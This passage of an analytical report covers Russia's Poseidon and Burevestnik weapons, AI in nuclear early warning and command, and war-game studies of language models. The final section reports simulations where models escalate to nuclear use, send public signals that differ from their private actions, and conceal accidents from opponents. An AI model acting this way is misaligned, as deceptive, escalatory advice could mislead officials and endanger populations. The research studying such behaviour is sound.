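where ρ is the density of seawater, g is gravity and H is the wave's height. For a 500-metre wave, this comes to about 310 million joules. A wave breaks if its height is more than about a seventh of its length, so this one would have to be at least 3.5 km long. A single such wave along 100 km of coast would contain as much energy as 26 megatons of TNT.

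Only about 5 per cent of the energy of an explosion in shallow water goes into waves, according to a 1996 American military study cited by Lemmer. At that rate, a two-megaton warhead would supply 0.1 megatons of wave energy and a 100-megaton warhead would supply 5. Both are far below 26 megatons, and the waves would spread in every direction, not just towards the coast. Much of the sea around Britain is also less than 200 metres deep, and a wave breaks before its height reaches the depth of the water.

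Gregg Spriggs, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, called the energy of a nuclear explosion "a drop in the bucket" compared with a natural tsunami. Even the Russian military commentator Viktor Baranetz dismissed nuclear tsunamis as a "lie", according to Business Insider's *A physicist says blowing up nuclear weapons in the ocean to trigger*. He said Status-6 was meant to destroy coastal industry and create "extensive zones of radioactive contamination".

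Radioactive contamination is a realistic danger, and Arms Control Wonk (2015) describes two ways to cause it. An underwater explosion can produce a base surge, a low cloud of radioactive mist that spreads outwards from the blast, as happened in the American Baker test at Bikini in 1946. Designers could also "salt" the bomb by surrounding it with a metal such as cobalt, which the explosion would make radioactive. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, so about 7 per cent would remain after 20 years. The page leaked in 2015 described lasting contamination as part of the weapon's mission, but there is no public evidence that Russia has built a salted warhead.

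### Days to cross an ocean

At 70 knots (130 km/h), Poseidon would take about 77 hours to travel 10,000 km. At 30 knots it would take about 180 hours, or seven and a half days. The Barents Sea is about 7,400 km from New York by water, a trip of 57 hours at full speed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour.

Such a slow weapon would be a poor choice for a disarming first strike. It cannot reach American missile silos, which are far inland, and missile submarines at sea would have moved long before it arrived. If Russia launched it together with its ballistic missiles, the missiles would land days earlier. If Russia sent it ahead and the US Navy heard it, the United States would have time to disperse its bombers and send more submarines to sea.

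The delay matters much less for retaliation, because a city cannot move and Poseidon could still destroy it days after the rest of the war was over. Some analysts therefore call it a "third-strike" weapon. Lemmer thinks it offers little beyond revenge, because it would arrive too late to limit the damage to Russia or persuade an enemy to stop.

Lieutenant Commander Joshua Portzer of the US Navy has suggested, however, that Russia could use Poseidon for a surprise attack on a naval base such as Norfolk or San Diego. A slow weapon can still achieve surprise if nobody detects it. A submarine could also release it 500 km from the coast, which would cut the journey to about four hours at full speed. Such an attack could cripple much of the American fleet, but the missiles in silos and the submarines at sea would survive. In the threshold for striking first, F, the harm Russia would suffer by attacking,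 would therefore hardly fall.

### What it has to do on its own

Poseidon needs a good deal of autonomy because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. A signal falls to 37 per cent of its strength over a distance, in metres, of about

503 ÷ √(4 × f),

where 4 is the approximate electrical conductivity of seawater in siemens per metre and f is the frequency in hertz. Navies often contact submarines at around 20,000 hertz, where this distance is only 1.8 metres. At 80 hertz, which requires an enormous transmitter, it is 28 metres. A signal would have to lose strength in this way about 36 times over to reach a depth of 1,000 metres, which leaves less than a thousand-trillionth of it. To receive orders by radio, Poseidon would have to rise towards the surface or send up an antenna.

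It cannot receive satellite navigation signals at depth either, so it would have to rely on inertial navigation. If its position error grew by 2 km a day, it would be about 6 km off course after 77 hours and 15 km off after 180. That might be accurate enough to contaminate a stretch of coast, but not to enter a harbour through a channel a few hundred metres wide. It could correct its position by comparing the seabed below with a stored map, or by rising to take a satellite fix.

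Obstacles are a smaller problem in the open ocean, where a well-planned route can avoid most underwater mountains. Near the coast, Poseidon might need sonar to detect them. At 70 knots, it would reach an obstacle detected 1 km ahead in only 28 seconds. The sonar pulses would also help defenders find the torpedo.

The reactor also has to run without a crew, so an automatic system must match its power to the torpedo's speed, keep it cool and respond to faults. On a crewed submarine, engineers can shut down a faulty reactor and restart it after a repair. If Poseidon's reactor shut down in mid-ocean, the mission would probably be over, so its designers may have set it to keep running despite faults that would shut down an ordinary reactor.

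Engineers could handle all of these tasks with fixed rules and classical control, and there is no public evidence that Poseidon uses AI. A Russian press article in 2016 suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the Russian government has said little about its software.

Attacking ships would be harder. In 2018 Russia's defence ministry said that Poseidon could attack aircraft carrier groups as well as coastal targets. A carrier moving at 30 knots could travel more than 4,000 km during a 77-hour approach. Poseidon would need fresh reports of the carrier's position or would have to find it by listening, which the torpedo's own noise makes difficult at high speed. It might also have to tell a carrier from a tanker without human help. Lemmer notes that some analysts doubt it could attack carrier groups, and no public evidence shows that it can select its own targets.

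No public evidence shows that Poseidon has any part in the decision to launch, either. A submarine crew would release it on orders, as with a ballistic missile. Perimeter, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership died, is separate from Poseidon. If officers enter a port's coordinates beforehand, the torpedo controls its route but not the choice of target or the decision to attack.

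That distinction would become less clear if Russia sent Poseidons out on patrol to wait for an order. Lemmer treats this as an open question. Sutton thinks it is unlikely, because a drone that could roam the oceans by itself would not need a giant submarine and could leave from a pier. The leaked drawing also seems to lack the buoyancy system and thrusters that a drone would need to move slowly or hover. This is fairly strong evidence that the main version is a torpedo. A rumoured second version, Skif, would wait on the seabed, where it would need a reliable way to receive a launch order.

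### Whether anyone could call it back

It is not publicly known whether Russia could recall, disarm or redirect a Poseidon. In August 2026, the Russian news site Lenta.ru described a Poseidon strike as impossible to cancel, but that is a press description, not a technical disclosure.

Poseidon could in principle be recalled if it rose at set times to listen for a coded order to turn away or disable its warhead. If it did so every 12 hours, it would cover about 1,550 km at full speed between checks. A government that agreed to a ceasefire just after a check would have to wait almost 12 hours to stop the weapon. Rising would also make the torpedo easier to find, so its designers might leave out the checks or make them rare.

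They would also have to decide what the drone does if it receives no signal, the same dilemma as with an uncrewed bomber that loses contact. Continuing to the target suits a weapon meant to retaliate after Russia's government has been destroyed, but a broken antenna could then cause an attack on a city after a war had ended. Changing the target mid-journey would require radio contact and a new route around the seabed.

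Even a good recall system might fail for some of the torpedoes. If Russia had launched six, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of receiving and obeying the order, the chance that all six would stop is only 53 per cent. The United States would struggle to verify the recall because it might not know where any of the torpedoes were. American leaders might doubt Russia's assurances and keep fighting, or Russia might have to reveal the torpedoes' routes so that the US Navy could hunt them down.

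### Burevestnik

Russia is also developing the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. General Valery Gerasimov, head of the General Staff, said that it flew 14,000 km in 15 hours on 21 October 2025 (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). That is about 930 km/h, slower than sound. Norwegian officials confirmed a test at Novaya Zemlya and said that the missile had flown much longer than before, but did not confirm the distance or time. In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), Hecla and Kemp measured the missile from Russian videos and modelled its engine. They concluded that air probably passes straight through the reactor, which would leave a radioactive trail. Their figures imply that it would release more than 300 terabecquerels of radioactive gas over 15 hours (a terabecquerel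 is a trillion decays per second). If they are right, this was the first flight of a nuclear-powered aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). An explosion during work on the missile killed at least five scientists in 2019.

Like Poseidon, Burevestnik seems best suited to retaliation, but Hecla and Kemp do not rule out a first-strike role, warning that it could loiter and then strike at a chosen time. People close to the Russian military have suggested that it can change its route to avoid defences, which would require some autonomy but not necessarily AI. It could receive radio signals in flight, so it should be easier to recall than Poseidon, if Russia has provided for that. Putin said after the 2025 flight that the armed forces still had to work out how to use it. In August 2026, two Russian aircraft that track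 missile tests were at Novaya Zemlya, possibly to prepare for another launch, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

### Insurance, duplication and new dangers

The best case for Poseidon is that no missile defence can stop it. Like Avangard, it insures Russia against future American defences, and the planned Golden Dome system may make Moscow value it more. The prospect of a few torpedoes heading for American ports would make an American first strike much less attractive. Poseidon would raise America's F in the threshold for striking first, while posing little threat to American silos or submarines at sea. This makes it close to Schelling's idea of a "good" weapon.

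But Russia already has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, and the 30 or so Poseidons that Russian media have described would add less than 2 per cent to that total. James Mattis, then US defence secretary, said in 2018 that Poseidon would not change the strategic balance because Russia could already hit American cities with missiles. The analyst Michael Kofman argued that improving existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper". The Insider also mentions accusations that one purpose of the project has been to siphon off state money.

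The insurance also depends on very few submarines. If both carriers were at sea and the US Navy had a 50% chance of sinking each one before it launched, Russia would lose all its Poseidons a quarter of the time, assuming the two outcomes were independent. Poseidon avoids missile defences, but its carriers are exposed to the same anti-submarine forces that threaten Russia's ballistic missile submarines.

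Poseidon poses some dangers even in peacetime. A torpedo this small has little room for reactor shielding, and an accident could spread radioactive material at sea. In 2021 the head of Norwegian intelligence told CNN that the weapons programme had already caused radiological accidents. It is also unclear whether Russia will build Poseidons with conventional warheads or without warheads. If the US Navy detected one approaching the coast, it would have to assume the drone carried a nuclear warhead.

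The Belgorod adds a risk of entanglement because it is also a spy submarine. It can carry a deep-diving minisub and underwater drones, and it belongs to a secretive directorate that analysts associate with mapping and possibly sabotaging seabed cables. In a conventional war, NATO would have good reason to sink it to protect those cables. Sinking it could also destroy up to six strategic nuclear weapons, and Moscow might mistake that for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

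## AI in early warning, missile defence and nuclear command

Governments would have days to decide what to do about a Poseidon heading for an American port, but a president has half an hour at most to respond to a report of incoming ballistic missiles. Computers already do much of the work in that time, mostly through automation that dates from the Cold War. Public evidence of machine learning is strongest for the first steps, in which software sorts sensor readings. There is almost none for the last steps, in which people order and carry out a launch.

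### One warning, step by step

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study by a former Pentagon space adviser, gives the fullest recent account of what would follow if an American satellite detected the heat of a rocket over Russia.

Detection is the first step in early warning. Since the 1970s, the satellite system has automatically distinguished rocket plumes from other sources of heat. A false detection triggers the steps that follow. If the system misses a launch, the president loses several minutes before a radar finds the missile.

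The system then has to classify the source, which might be a missile, a satellite launch or sunlight on a cloud. It could mistake a rocket carrying a weather satellite for an attack. Hays describes American work on using AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and Missile Defense Agency experiments in picking out missiles in cluttered data.

It is unclear how much of this is in use. A policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, but does not name any. By contrast, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees "no evidence" that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan is a retired American general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's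 programme for analysing surveillance data with AI. The disagreement may be about definitions, since writers differ on whether 1970s pattern-matching software counts as AI.

Next, radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States look for the missile, and computers calculate its path and likely target. Planners hope AI will eventually divide this work among American and allied radars, so that they can keep tracking the missile even if an enemy jams some of them. A tracking error could make one missile look like two, or move the predicted impact point from the ocean to Washington.

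People take over at the assessment stage. Officers hold scripted conferences, first to judge the warning data and then, if the attack looks real, to coordinate a response with the president. They look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. AI could match up the sensor data faster, but if it made an error, everyone in the conference would start from the same mistake.

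The president then hears the options. Planners prepare many of them in advance, and Strategic Command can adapt them to the crisis. Hays suggests using AI tools to simulate how an enemy might react to each option, although tests of language models in simulated crises give reasons for caution. If the software ranked a slower or non-nuclear response low, a president with six minutes left might never hear of it.

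To give an order, the president confirms his identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command centre puts the decision into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including satellites, radio and aircraft. AI might steer messages around jamming or a cyberattack faster than people could. Hays rates this use of AI as a medium risk, because the rerouting could cut off key decision-makers and shift authority to others without anyone choosing this.

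Finally, crews check the message and carry it out. No one can launch alone, and electronic locks prevent most American nuclear weapons from arming without the right codes. Hays discusses using AI to look for anomalies at this stage, but only as a possibility. The locks are meant to slow a launch, so software designed for speed could undo some of their benefit, and a mistake at this stage might be irreversible.

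Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of this chain. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, has described the Pentagon as integrating AI while it modernises nuclear command, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. His description does not establish how far AI will be integrated into nuclear command itself.

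### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms. Divide time into short intervals, and suppose that an attack occurs in one interval in a million. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 intervals. Over a million intervals, it produces on average 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

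0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent.

About 99 per cent of the detector's alarms are false, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent. This chance is the leader's p in the rule for striking first, and it is far below the thresholds of 50 and 80 per cent in the earlier examples.

With a second sensor of the same quality, action could require an alarm from both. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in only one interval in 100 million, and a joint alarm is then about 99 per cent likely to be real. But the pair misses about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent.

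| Arrangement | Real alarms per million intervals | False alarms per million intervals | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |
| Two improved sensors that share 10% of their false alarms | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |

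In the fourth row, one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that fools both sensors, which is enough to reduce near-certainty to about even odds. The last row shows how AI could make warning less reliable while appearing to improve it. New software has cut each sensor's false alarms by 90 per cent, but both sensors use the same software, so a tenth of the remaining false alarms now affect both. This makes the pair much less trustworthy than the old pair, whose sensors were independent.

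Shared software is a realistic worry because no country has sensor recordings of a large nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train their programs on test launches, space launches and simulations. If the satellite and radar teams used the same simulated attacks, their programs could learn the same mistakes.

Shared data can cause the same problem. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The screens agreed only because their data came from the same source. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alarm never escalated to a missile attack conference.

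The example also assumes a high rate of attack. If each interval lasts a minute, one attack in a million intervals means one about every two years. At one in a billion, or roughly one every 1,900 years, even a joint alarm from two independent sensors would be real only 9 per cent of the time. Officers therefore have good reason to doubt an alarm on a quiet day. In a crisis, they would already think an attack more likely and would believe the same alarm more readily, at a time when jamming and unusual military movements made errors more likely.

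### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Relations with Washington were very bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

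Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, he reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had not confirmed an attack. He later said he had been only about 50 percent sure that the alarm was false. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

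Petrov could not launch missiles himself. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so the common claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far. But he did not pass the false warning on to them as real.

The case supports human judgement more strongly than it counts against AI. A program that took account of the sun's position might have rejected the reflections at once, but its engineers would first have had to anticipate the problem or have examples of it in the training data. Petrov could assess the alarm without having seen this fault before, because he used knowledge from outside the satellite system about how a war would probably begin.

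### Russia's warning system and Perimeter

Russia began launching a newer generation of warning satellites in 2015, and it also has large radars around its borders. How many of the satellites still work is uncertain. If few do, Russia would depend more on its radars and would often have no second kind of sensor to check them against. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews.

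Russia follows broadly the same steps as the United States. Computers process the sensor data, the General Staff assesses it, and the president decides. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases. Much less is publicly known about Russia's software than about American software, and there is no good evidence on whether any of it learns from data.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", to ensure that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command, and from Hoffman, who interviewed him.

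In their account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then wait for a loss of contact with the leadership and for evidence of nuclear explosions from sensors that measured light, radiation and ground shocks. If both occurred, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. The Soviet military tested the system in November 1984 and put it on duty in 1985.

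Accounts of Perimeter differ mainly on the crew's role. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version, but some accounts still describe the system as able to launch without human involvement. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said the system was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Outsiders do not know what the improvements were, whether the crew still makes the final decision to launch, or whether the system is switched off in peacetime.

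The original Perimeter was automated but did not need AI, because it checked a few conditions against fixed rules. Russia could have added machine-learning software since then, for instance to interpret sensor data, but no public evidence shows that it has.

Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who trusts it can wait to see whether a suspected attack is real, because Russia could still retaliate if the leader were killed. This benefit depends on the system working as Yarynich described, with a crew. If Russia had removed the crew, an earthquake or an industrial explosion during a communications failure might trigger a launch.

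### China's move towards launch on warning

China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, but it is now building the means to respond sooner. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a paper for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that China's November 2025 white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities of its nuclear force. This wording is consistent with launch on warning but does not commit China to it.

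The Pentagon's 2025 report on China is more definite, describing an "early warning counterstrike" posture that amounts to launch on warning. It estimates that Chinese satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes left if an American missile took 30 minutes to arrive, and about 11 if a submarine-launched missile took 15.

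The Pentagon says China has also probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles. Silos are easy to find, which gives China a reason to launch early. But if most of its warheads are normally in storage, as Kristensen thinks, China may be able to launch only part of its force on warning.

Launching on warning is compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first only if the warning is correct. If China launched in response to a false alarm, it would break that promise while believing it was retaliating.

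Saalman cites an assessment that a nuclear order would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. This shortens the chain of command but leaves fewer people to question an order. The evidence on AI is weaker. Saalman relies largely on technical papers and press reports, and often describes what AI could add to a Chinese system rather than what it does now. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts a glider's course, and a state missile company began research in 2015 on using machine learning to combine data from several radars.

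### Finding the other side's missiles

AI's role in finding targets may affect nuclear war more than any role it has in ordering a launch. Mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding, and software that can search huge numbers of satellite images or sonar recordings could make them easier to find.

A disarming strike would still be extremely difficult. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker's software has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average, about ten launchers will escape, and the attacker has about a one in 38,000 chance of finding them all. Even with a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, at least one escapes about 63 per cent of the time.

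However, a country may start to fear for its ability to retaliate long before an attacker is confident of destroying it. Saalman summarises a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argues that AI can cause trouble merely by making that ability less credible. The country does not know how good the other side's software is and may assume the worst.

American military commands propose and vet nuclear targets, but no public document shows that AI selects them. Shanahan worries that AI could affect nuclear planning less directly. Computer vision of the kind used in Project Maven might wrongly identify a convoy as mobile missiles leaving their base. An analyst might include this in an intelligence report, and a nuclear planner might read the report without knowing that software made the identification.

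The Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other networks can feed into them, so an audit limited to the nuclear systems would miss errors that originate in those networks. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns about AI agents, programs that can act across several networks on their own, because it is harder to specify everything an agent must not do than to give it a task.

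### Golden Dome and the speed of interception

Hypersonic gliders make it harder to confirm a satellite warning independently, because radar may detect them only minutes before they arrive. A president who waited for radar confirmation could run out of time. The problem is worse to the south, where, as Hays notes, the United States has closed two warning radars, in Texas and Georgia.

Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) reports a $1.2 billion order for ten tracking satellites that should begin launching in 2029. The Pentagon is also looking for commercial sensors that can tell missiles from decoys and guide interceptors. But if the new satellites detect heat, as the existing ones do, they cannot fully replace radar as a second kind of evidence. Hays adds that the older warning satellites went through a strict nuclear certification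 that newer networks have not, so it is unclear how much weight officers should give to the newer networks' data.

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would connect such sensors to interceptors on land, at sea and in space. General Michael A. Guetlein, the programme's director, estimates the cost at about $185 billion through 2035 (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, 2026). Outside estimates exceed a trillion dollars, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein says the technology already exists and the difficulty is joining it together.

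The software that connects Golden Dome's parts came first. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026) reports that Guetlein called it a "glue layer" on top of existing command systems and wanted it delivered by summer 2026. The first two large tests, one in New Mexico in June, checked this software and new links between sensors and weapons. Nine companies are guiding its development. Guetlein did not mention AI in his statement to the Senate, but companies that hope to supply the system do mention it. Patrick Biltgen of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that some situations might need a "full auto mode", according to a SpaceNews article reposted by Space4Peace (2025).

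Biltgen's employer sells AI, but the arithmetic supports part of the argument. Suppose a radar first detects a glider 400 km away, approaching at 3 km/s. An interceptor based at the target flies at 2 km/s and has to meet the glider at least 50 km out. The defenders have to fire within 92 seconds of detection. If they want to see whether the first interceptor hits before firing a second, they have to launch the first within about 29 seconds, which leaves a person time to do little more than press a button.

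Interceptors in space might have even less time, because some would aim to hit a missile during the few minutes its engines burn. Warrior Maven's *Defense Secretary Calls Golden Dome a Generational Investment* adds that scale is also a problem, because the satellites would watch the whole world at once and software would have to assign weapons to targets.

None of this means that a computer should also decide on nuclear retaliation. Suppose an interceptor costs $20 million and has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a warhead that would do $100 billion of damage. Firing is worthwhile if the chance that the warhead is real exceeds

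20 million ÷ (0.5 × 100 billion) = 0.04 per cent.

The single-sensor alarm in the earlier example, with a 1 per cent chance of being real, easily passes this test, but it would be an absurd basis for a nuclear launch. A launch on a false alarm would kill huge numbers of people and probably bring retaliation. A country that fails to fire an interceptor in time can lose a city, but one that waits to retaliate can still do so if enough of its submarines survive.

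Automatic interception still carries risks. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A space-based interceptor that had to fire within a minute or two might destroy a Chinese or Russian rocket carrying a satellite. False alarms could also use up scarce interceptors, and an enemy might try to cause such alarms with decoys.

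The two decisions can also become linked. If Golden Dome's computers classified a signal as an attack and began firing interceptors, the president would learn of the warning and the response at the same time. The president would then find it harder to treat the warning as one doubtful reading that officers had yet to check.

### More time to think, or less

The best argument for AI in warning systems is that it could give people more time. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists suggests that software could give leaders earlier warning by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and intelligence data. Saving five minutes would give a president 11 minutes to decide instead of six. Some Chinese academics see the same benefit. Saalman reports that one at Dalian Maritime University expects more reliable detection to reduce misjudgement. The Tsinghua report also argues that better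 reconnaissance could give credible information to rivals who do not trust each other.

The five minutes help only if governments use them to think. Commanders might instead expect a faster decision, or an enemy might speed up its own system in response. Hays therefore recommends prioritising resilience over speed, so that a damaged or deceived component does not make the rest fail.

Automation bias is a serious objection because stress and lack of time make it worse. Hays cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, as an example of what can happen when decisions have to be made too fast. The ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, so this was not simply a case of people trusting a faulty machine. Having people in the loop did not save the airliner, and better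 software might not have either.

Deliberate deception is harder to test for than ordinary error. An enemy could tamper with the training data, feed false signals to a sensor or break into the software to make the system report a false attack or miss a real one. Older systems can also be deceived, but operators may have fewer clues about why a large neural network got the answer wrong.

The Federation's memo proposes testing the operators together with the software, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure, and having specialists attack both. This would reveal more than measuring the software's accuracy alone. But even a realistic exercise cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, and Shanahan doubts that any current simulation can represent the whole nuclear command system in a crisis.

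The risks also vary greatly with the task. Hays puts maintenance planning and training simulators in the lowest risk category. The highest includes AI-directed launch without human approval, and automated threat assessment by a model that nobody can explain, even if a president still gives the order. The base-rate example supports that ranking. An AI that examined the radar data separately, with its own training data, could provide a useful check on the satellites, but one that merged both sets of data into a single high-confidence assessment could leave officers without the kind of independent evidence that NORAD officers had in 1979.

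## Experiments on AI and automated nuclear decisions

Because nobody can use a real nuclear crisis to test how AI would rank a president's options, researchers put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into invented crises and record what they choose. The models threaten nuclear attack fairly readily, but how often they carry one out ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on how researchers set up the test.

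This work began in 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. That year, Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

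### A tournament of 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both players moved at once, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw the actions described in words, without numbers. Once a player's action reached the nuclear part of the ladder, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push it up by one to three rungs, and only that player would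 know it was an accident.

The table gives the percentage of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level (a game against itself counts as two appearances).

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0 | 7 | 14 |

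At least one player reached the tactical level in 95 per cent of games and the level of threats against cities in 76 per cent. King's College London, where Payne is a professor of strategy, publicised both figures. Press coverage included Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

The 95 per cent figure counts every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards, including two higher rungs that are threats to strike rather than strikes. A model that jumped straight to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon, and Payne mentions three such threats in games where no player had yet used one.

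It also counts games rather than decisions. The two players made about 650 choices. Only 28 were at the tactical level or above and had a following turn that showed the opponent's reaction. Even if both players had ended every game with a choice at that level, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all choices.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated the conflict beyond the level it had chosen. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game.

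No model chose any of the eight rungs of the ladder that involved giving ground, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Using nuclear weapons rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only four of the 28 actions mentioned above.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent about an accident, although the prompts suggested considering it. Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression.

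### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. In one of these, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and launched a tactical nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

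If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, a split as uneven as one in six against eight in eight would occur only about three times in 1,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the deadline may not be the only cause. Two of the four deadline scenarios also included a warning that the model's country or government would be destroyed if it lost, and one of those two stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The mineral scenario is better evidence for a deadline effect because it threatened economic loss rather than destruction, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there.

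A safety evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

The differences between models are less certain. Claude reached the tactical level in 12 of 14 appearances and GPT-5.2 in nine, but two identical models would produce a gap at least that large by chance nearly 40 per cent of the time.

### Did the game reward escalation?

In each turn, territory shifted towards the player whose action was higher on the ladder, and a big enough lead ended the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. A player who conceded would usually lose territory. The models could not see the numbers behind the rules, but they could see what earlier moves had gained. In some scenarios, they were also told that backing down would drive away allies or invite challenges around the world. Their refusal to concede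 is therefore weak evidence of what a model would advise a government that mainly wanted to avoid war.

The roles may have shaped behaviour too. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" because it treated its unpredictability as a weapon, but the instructions for one of the two leaders already called him unpredictable. Payne answers that the models played both leaders and kept their own styles. This is reasonable because the same scenario could produce very different games. In a crisis about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same crisis against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

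Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call the study thoughtful but object to the conclusions others have drawn from it. They argue that war games exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models provides data about language models but very little about how people would behave. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and little has been written on how to accept defeat. To make deterrence credible, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private.

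This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it against the training data. Even if it is right, the behaviour could still do harm, because a model that learned its strategy from threats people have made could recommend threats to an official who asked for advice.

### Five answers to one question

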